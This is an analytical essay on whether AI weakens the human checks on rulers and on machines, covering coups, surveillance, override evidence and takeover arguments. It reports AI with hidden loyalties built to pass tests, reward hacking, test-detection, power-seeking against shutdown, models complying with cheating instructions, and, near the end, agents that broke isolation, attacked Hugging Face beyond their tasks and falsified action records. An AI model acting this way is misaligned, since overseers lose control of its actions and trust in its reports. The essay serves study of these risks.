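In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They argue that this is partly because peaceful campaigns attract more people, including soldiers' friends and relatives, which makes the soldiers less willing to shoot. Campaigns were much more likely to win when soldiers or police defected. That doesn't prove the defections caused the victories,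 since soldiers also abandon a government when they expect it to fall.

Governments seem to have got better at surviving protest. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Chenoweth had earlier observed that no campaign failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part, but later found exceptions. In Bahrain in 2011, more than 6 per cent took part and the monarchy survived. It had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. These men had no relatives among the protesters, and an army of machines would have none in any population, so Bahrain is one of the better historical guides to what such an army might do for a ruler.

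### The policemen who could have said no

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the crimes of Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans from the Hamburg area. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, set aside the men who could work and shoot everyone else. He wept over the order, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the shooters kept going until some 1,500 people were dead. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

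Browning found no sign that the men who refused suffered serious punishment. He attributed much of the killing to conformity, because a man who refused left it to his comrades and looked weak in front of them.

The men's distress made the killing harder to organise, but it saved nobody. After Józefów their superiors got around the problem by giving much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war and using the battalion more for clearing ghettos and loading trains.

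These cases suggest that rulers' dependence on people has protected some groups far more than others. The militiamen in Leipzig faced their neighbours, while the policemen in Józefów faced foreigners whom their government had spent nine years teaching them to despise. Replacing those policemen with machines might therefore have made little difference to the victims. Obedient AI would remove much more protection from a population that soldiers regard as their own, and that protection also makes it hard to seize power in a democracy.

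### How a few people could stage a coup with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The report says this is far beyond the AI of 2025. It estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain.

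The first danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Suppose an army under threat of war buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the robots obey him. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Even if no one was planning a coup when the army bought the robots, he could later give an illegal order that some of them carry out.

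Writing a better rule is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each declare the other's orders illegal, and somebody would have to decide in advance what a robot does. A robot that refuses orders too readily is useless in a war, and generals may not want a machine to judge the law at all.

Even good rules could fail to stop AI with hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell AI systems that already obey him to build the next generation so that it looks law-abiding but secretly serves him. Each generation could do the same to the next, and the army could eventually buy one that passes every test because it behaves perfectly until he orders otherwise. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal, but only crudely. Hiding a loyalty in a leading model in 2025 would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed,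 but there may be no human colleagues to notice once AI does the research.

Exclusive access is the danger that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies that can compete, a government could merge the remaining ones for security, and a company whose AI improves itself could get far ahead of its rivals. Within the winning project, only a handful of executives or officials might have access to the most dangerous abilities. They could use these abilities to hack an army's robots, or to design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers who might reveal the plan. They would not have to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups, provided the others did not intervene.

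Each of these makes the others easier. Exclusive access helps a leader hide an AI system's loyalties, because outside inspectors have only weaker AI to search with. Secretly loyal systems can create exclusive access by working badly for everyone except their master. Forethought combines these in an invented story about Dr Nathan Reeves, whom the American government puts in charge of its only AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and uses it to plant a hidden loyalty in every later system. When the president moves towards a war, Reeves has the army's robots surround the White House.

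Plotters could also use AI in a coup while the soldiers are still human. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and plotters often won by convincing everyone else that they had already won. The tank crews in Moscow had to work out for themselves which side was winning. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the rest of the army supported the coup.

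These scenarios show how a coup might work, but not how likely one is. Until robots can do nearly all physical work, a ruler will still need people to run power stations, repair drones and make chips, so he could face a strike even if machines had replaced his soldiers. But the number of people whose cooperation he needs would probably shrink for years before it reached zero, and a smaller group is easier to pay, watch and frighten.

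### What existing AI already does for rulers

Governments already use AI for surveillance on a large scale. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

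It is harder to tell whether the cameras worked, because officials bought them where they expected trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest but does not depend on what officials buy. Good protest weather increased unrest in places with little facial recognition, but increased it less in places that had already bought a lot. The economists concluded that the technology suppressed protest, although they could not measure the effect directly. They counted unrest from news reports, so their count would also fall if the same officials became better at keeping protests out of the news.

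They also found that companies produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract than before it. Spending on repression helped to pay for better AI, some of which could be used for more repression.

This study shows AI replacing people who do surveillance, which was much of the Stasi's work. But it doesn't show AI replacing the people who use force, because police still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify.

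The best evidence on obedience comes from experiments on small-scale cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the result themselves, compared with 12 to 16 per cent when they could hand the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

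The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language and gave them to human agents and language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models complied about 93 per cent of the time and the humans 42 per cent. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. A rule explicitly forbidding that kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance with instructions to cheat but usually did not eliminate it.

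Lying about a die roll is far less serious than taking part in a massacre, and companies have since replaced the models in the study. The study may also overstate how readily people refuse. Its human agents received a written request from a stranger, with no officer or comrades watching. Most of Browning's policemen, who were among officers and comrades, kept shooting. Under real orders, the gap between machines and people could be much smaller.

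The goal-setting result may matter more for rulers. People who would not tell a lie, or even explicitly ask for one, were willing to turn a dial towards profit. Similarly, a president who could not bring himself to order a shooting might still tell an AI system to clear the square by morning.

### Could a tyranny last forever?

Tyrants have so far ruled only for a limited time. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule and Pol Pot's, and old age ended Stalin's and Mao's. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But a dictator's death can still save lives. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors, who were not democrats either, announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

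AI could take away this escape. The Forethought paper suggests that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI, and have AI systems preserve and pursue his goals long after his death. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had earlier described how this could work in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). A digital system can be copied exactly, whereas a human successor would have goals of his own. Many copies in different places could check one another and restore any that had changed. If they also controlled all the weapons, they could stop anyone under the regime from changing it. A foreign power could still destroy the regime, unless the regime already ruled the world.

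Nobody knows how many people such a regime would kill. A ruler who felt perfectly secure might kill fewer than Stalin did, but he would have no practical reason to keep people alive if machines did all the work. At Rummel's original worldwide rate for democide, 5.6 million people out of eight billion would be killed each year, matching his total for 1900 to 1987 in about thirty years. There is no particular reason to expect that rate, but under lock-in a much lower one would eventually reach the same total.

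### An estimate of 23 per cent

Few people have estimated how likely it is that power will become extremely concentrated. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem.

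More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. An autocrat already rules a country, so the first route needs no coup, and the country would only have to outgrow the others. A government of a familiar kind could fall under the limit of 25, since China's Politburo, the party's top leadership body, began its current term in 2022 with 24 members. Routes that depend on a company's leader come to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

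The author warns that the ranges are wide and that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can help keep guesses consistent, but it can't make them better informed. Readers could reasonably take the ranking of the routes more seriously than the total.

The figure needs two adjustments before anyone uses it to compare risks. It is conditional on both assumptions, so someone who thinks there is an even chance that they hold should count about 11.5 per cent from this source, plus whatever chance they see of a lasting power grab if the assumptions fail. The figure is also only the probability that a few people gain control. It doesn't measure what they would do with that control, and some of them might be kind.

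### Will citizens, rivals or the AI itself stop them?

Citizens can use AI too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, accepts in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency. But he argues that it also helps activists organise and resist, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects that voters could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements, which used to take time and expertise.

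This would help most where exposure still has consequences, such as before an election or in court. It might also have helped against the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward, at least until Mao learned the truth and carried on anyway. But the marchers in Leipzig already knew what their government was like. They needed the men with guns to hold back, and better information helps with that only while humans hold the guns. Besides the hopeful scenario, Page describes a darker one in which AI watches everyone, as the screens do in Orwell's *1984*.

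Rivals will also have AI. Power is still fairly spread out today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one per cent. If many governments, companies and courts had equally good AI, they could use it to defend themselves against each other's hackers. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country under those conditions, but worries that they won't last, because the leading project may keep its best systems to itself. Foreign rivals also do little to protect people inside a country. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1989, but they didn't protect the protesters in Beijing.

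A usurper who stakes his life on his own AI also takes a large risk, because he might lose control of it. Ball mentions the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not foreseen. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in lectures that year that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which reproduces the lectures, he thinks no proposed fix is reliable yet.

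That risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who believed his AI was loyal, and an AI hiding its aims would seem loyal. Forethought researchers expect that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves. His subjects would then have an AI ruler instead of a human one, which may or may not be worse for them. If engineers learn to make AI reliably loyal, however, the plotter no longer runs this risk, and his subjects lose whatever protection it gave them.

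## Does human control save lives where machines already share the decision?

Nobody has yet staged a coup with AI, so researchers can only estimate its effects. But people and machines already share decisions about how to drive, what disease a patient has and whom to bomb, so researchers can compare what happens with and without a person in charge. The results are mixed. Replacing human drivers with self-driving cars seems to have prevented hundreds of injuries in a few American cities, while a Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer warning in 1983 may have prevented a nuclear war.

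### Driving without a driver

Waymo's driverless taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death, regardless of who was at fault. The 95 per cent reduction means about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

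Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it publishes the data, and its crash counts come from reports it must file with a federal regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco (35 per cent fewer crashes) than in Phoenix (76 per cent).

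Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) give some reasons for caution about that analysis in *Rise of the machines*. They had to judge from short, partly censored descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. And the average human driver includes the drunk and the distracted, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

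Waymo's cars make different mistakes from human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the crashes where the Waymo may have contributed, it had usually stopped in a bad place. One stopped on a freeway just past an entrance ramp. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

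None of this shows yet that fewer people die. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over Waymo's full mileage. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If deaths happen at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ is about 3. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report.

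Waymo has driven almost that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear of a Waymo that was leaving the road to park. The rider landed in front of another car and died in hospital. The death counts in this comparison even though few people would blame the Waymo. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and each further death would increase that distance. Waymo says it has driven too little to draw a conclusion about deaths.

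The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, roughly five times Uppsala's count of deaths from organised violence in 2025. If driverless cars prevented a third of these road deaths, they would save more people than ending all of that violence. But most road deaths happen in poorer countries, on roads very different from those where Waymo operates.

Having a person ready to take over does not always make a self-driving car safer. When an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the safety driver was looking at her phone. IIHS warns that supervising a car is so monotonous that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In January 2026, a May Mobility safety driver in Atlanta fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

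People still control driverless cars in other ways. Waymo's staff help remotely when a car can't identify what is around it, and a government can take a whole fleet off the road, as California did with Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman about 20 feet. The power to stop a fleet matters because cars with the same software can all fail at once, which human drivers don't do even though they make more mistakes. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

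### Doctors who overrule a better machine

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When people sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people replaced some of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, probably because people who were good at the task could also tell when to trust the AI.

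Doctors using the language model GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone in one trial and about as well in another. In the first, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. The doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In the second trial (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

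Tests on written cases can overstate how well AI diagnoses patients, because somebody has already picked out the facts that matter. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek help. Given the whole scenario, the language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who described it to the models in their own words did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who didn't use the models. They left out symptoms or missed the right suggestion when a model made it. An unsupervised AI doctor would still depend on what its patients tell it.

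The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated the risk first, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. Results from 2025 showed 29 per cent more cancers detected in the AI group, with 44 per cent less reading. The follow-up, published in 2026, counted cancers that appeared between screenings, including those the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

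So Swedish hospitals could give up almost half of their human checks without measurable harm. But a radiologist still decided every case, so the trial didn't test what would happen if none did. It also hasn't shown whether fewer women die, and finding out would take many more years.

Doctors who work with AI may also lose the skill they need to overrule it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. But if the effect is real, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the machine's mistakes would need to have them practise without it.

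### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. A person with this bias may act on a false alarm, or overlook a danger because no alarm went off.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with grades that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggested grade was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent this. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) found that doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI made about 85 per cent accurate diagnoses with sound advice from ChatGPT, and 73 per cent when the advice contained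 planted errors in half of the cases. People did worst when the machine was wrong, which is when a human check is supposed to help.

In war, people have less time to decide, and mistakes can kill. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. The operators could have held their fire, but a British inquiry noted that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

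Approval can also become a formality because commanders want more targets than anyone can check. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval". The officers said the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten, which would be up to 3,700 people.

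The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute or count how many people on the list died because of an error. If the officers are right, though, the humans who took part in every decision had hardly any control over it.

Slower approval would not have prevented all of the deaths they described. They also said that, early in the war, commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. People set that limit, and it would have applied even if the machine had identified every militant correctly.

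The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines in Iraq agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. He reasoned that a robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and that because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can wait until it is sure that someone is an enemy before firing. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any shot that broke the rules.

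The shooting down of an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 supports him. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* fired on the plane and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, reported that it was diving towards them.

But nobody has tested Arkin's robot the way Waymo has tested its cars. An army would have to show that the robot could recognise a man trying to surrender, or a farmer with a rifle, while an enemy tried to fool it. Lavender was a different kind of system, reportedly meant to find more people to attack, whereas Arkin's governor was meant to stop attacks.

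### The officer who disbelieved his screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

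Petrov may not have saved the world, because he couldn't launch missiles and the generals above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. He later said he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. But he doubted the warning when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were terrible and a false report could have done enormous harm.

People also cause false alarms. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction.

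According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise and still rely on a language model to summarise the intelligence and list his options. Automation bias would then matter a great deal, so researchers have started to study what such models recommend.

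### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

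*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

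| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages include only three cases of full nuclear war, and Gemini chose one of them. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the opponent was in Petrov's position, with no direct way to tell an error from an attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

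GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of the games without one. It lost every open-ended game to the other models, so anyone who had tested it only in those games would have thought it too cautious.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on single decisions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the rate at which models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

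Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the models many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 26 per cent of such games, if the turns were independent. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the situations the models faced. Payne's models played rival leaders, remembered earlier betrayals and could lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues' models gave advice on one decision at a time.

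Neither study shows that a human leader would do better. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been few crises as severe as Payne's, and people playing a game might use nuclear weapons more readily than a president would. The most important finding for human control may be that all five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A general who asks once gets one recommendation with a plausible reason, and wouldn't know that the model might have given a different one a minute later.

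### When is an override worth having?

A person who can overrule a machine will catch some of its errors and spoil some of its correct decisions. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share $p$ of cases. The person catches a share $c$ of these errors and wrongly overrules a share $w$ of the correct decisions. The person reduces the number of errors only if

$$pc > (1-p)w.$$

In an invented example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A supervisor who catches half of those errors leaves 50, but if he also overrules one in fifty of the 9,900 correct decisions, he adds 198 new errors, for a total of 248. He reduces the total only if he overrules fewer than about one in 200 of the correct decisions. This gets harder as the machine improves, so a driver who grabs the wheel from a very good self-driving car is likely to make things worse.

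The formula treats every error as equally bad. Multiplying each side by the harm its error would do corrects for this. If the Soviet Union had launched its missiles because of a false alarm, hundreds of millions of people might have died. If it had ignored a real attack by five missiles, it would have suffered terribly but could still have struck back from submarines and surviving silos. The first error was so much worse that Petrov was right to report the alarm as false even though he was only half sure.

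Nobody could have measured $p$ for the Soviet satellites. Waymo's error rate comes from hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving, but no country has a record of real nuclear attacks to test its warning system on, and the engineers evidently hadn't prepared for that night's sunlight. A low error rate in tests is also weak evidence about situations the tests left out, as GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline showed.

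Human override therefore tends to increase deaths where people agree on the goal and the machine is measurably better at achieving it. Override can save lives when the machine makes an error that no test has covered, provided the person has some other way to notice. Petrov could check the satellite warning against radar and what he knew of American strategy. An officer with 20 seconds and a name on a list has almost nothing to check the name against, so he adds little safety even if the machine is bad.

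### Why better machines don't settle who should be in charge

Almost everyone wants the same result from driving and screening, so researchers can count crashes and missed cancers to judge which arrangement works best. Questions about power are mostly about which result to aim for. A fleet of driverless taxis that never crashed could still be programmed to refuse rides to a protest or to deliver a dissident to the police. Arkin's governor could be misused too, since whoever owns the robot can rewrite the rules or switch them off. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who may set such limits on a model's military use.

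These cases also concern errors in single decisions. The Great Leap Forward was a policy, and more accurate machines would have helped Mao carry it out.

The evidence creates a difficulty for people who want to keep power dispersed. If soldiers make more mistakes than machines, an army can save lives on most days by taking decisions away from them. But then nobody would be left to refuse if a ruler ordered the army to fire on a crowd, and accident statistics don't measure that risk. A hospital doesn't create this risk when it uses software in place of one of the two radiologists who read each scan.

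## What harm could AI do outside human control?

A government can take driverless cars off the road, and a hospital can stop using its screening software. AI that nobody could stop might kill far more people than cars or missed cancers do, possibly everyone. Nothing like that has happened, so researchers judge the danger from a theoretical argument, a few incidents from 2026 and experts' guesses at how likely it is, which range from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

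### The argument for a takeover

The argument begins with the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. AI could help engineers build better AI, and it could earn a lot of money to pay for more research. Bales describes both feedback loops and notes that diminishing returns could stop either. If the loops continue, AI may come to outperform people at nearly everything.

The goals of these systems could differ from what their makers wanted. Engineers shape a language model's goals indirectly, by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. If they reward it for writing programs that pass a set of tests, it might learn to write good programs or to fool the tests, and the engineers would see the same score either way.

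An AI system with the wrong goal could be dangerous even without hating anyone. Power helps with almost any goal, and a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so one that plans ahead has a reason to seek power and to keep people from stopping it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this depends on the system and the limits around it, so a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

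The system would also have to defeat the people trying to stop it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discussed this in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. They could hack, manipulate people, invent weapons and take over robots.

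Shutting down rogue AI systems might be hard. Christiano thinks AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government cut the power to data centres, ordinary citizens might not know whether it was fighting rogue AI or was itself abusing AI. But until robots could replace people in physical work, an AI system, like a human usurper, would have to pay, deceive or threaten people to do it.

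In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a version of the argument. Each estimate assumes that the steps above it have happened, and all the steps have to happen by 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
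| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for these steps multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first two steps look much more likely now than when he wrote, and treating both as certain while keeping his other original probabilities gives about 10 per cent. Most of the remaining dispute is over whether engineers can align such systems and whether misaligned ones could overpower humans.

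### Would a takeover be worth it to the AI?

A takeover is risky for whoever attempts it, and an AI system might do well enough without one. Suppose success is worth $W$ to the system, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and cooperating with people is worth $S$. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it pays only when

$$pW > S.$$

If ruling the world is worth $W$ = 100 to an AI system, a system that gets 60 by cooperating needs a better than 60 per cent chance of winning to make an attempt worthwhile. A system that already gets 99 needs near certainty, so one with modest goals would rarely have reason to try. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, and only an insatiable system gains much from ruling the world.

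The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists other ways a scenario like Christiano's could end well. An AI system that tampered with its own scoring might collect the reward and do nothing further, or the risks might deter it. People might also notice in time.

These reasons to expect fewer attempts get weaker as AI improves. Greater ability raises $p$, and $S$ falls if people intend to retrain or delete the system. Mowshowitz also points out that a system that had seized control of its own scoring might take over the world just to stop people from taking that control back. If many different systems are running, only some of them need ambitious goals for an attempt to occur.

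Another objection is that AI may not weigh up outcomes like this at all. Most people don't steal even when they could get away with it, and few of them work out the odds first. Bales mentions that training might similarly teach AI to rule out certain means, such as harming people, whatever its goal. Such learned limits could be a strong safeguard. He also mentions the view that any system clever enough to seize power would also see why it should care about people. That seems a weak safeguard, since clever people have planned massacres.

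Training can also teach a model bad habits, and developers may struggle to tell whether it has learned good or bad ones. According to Gibbs, Christiano said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the tester appears to want.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

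Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but expected the automated scorer to check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

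Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and did not join, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

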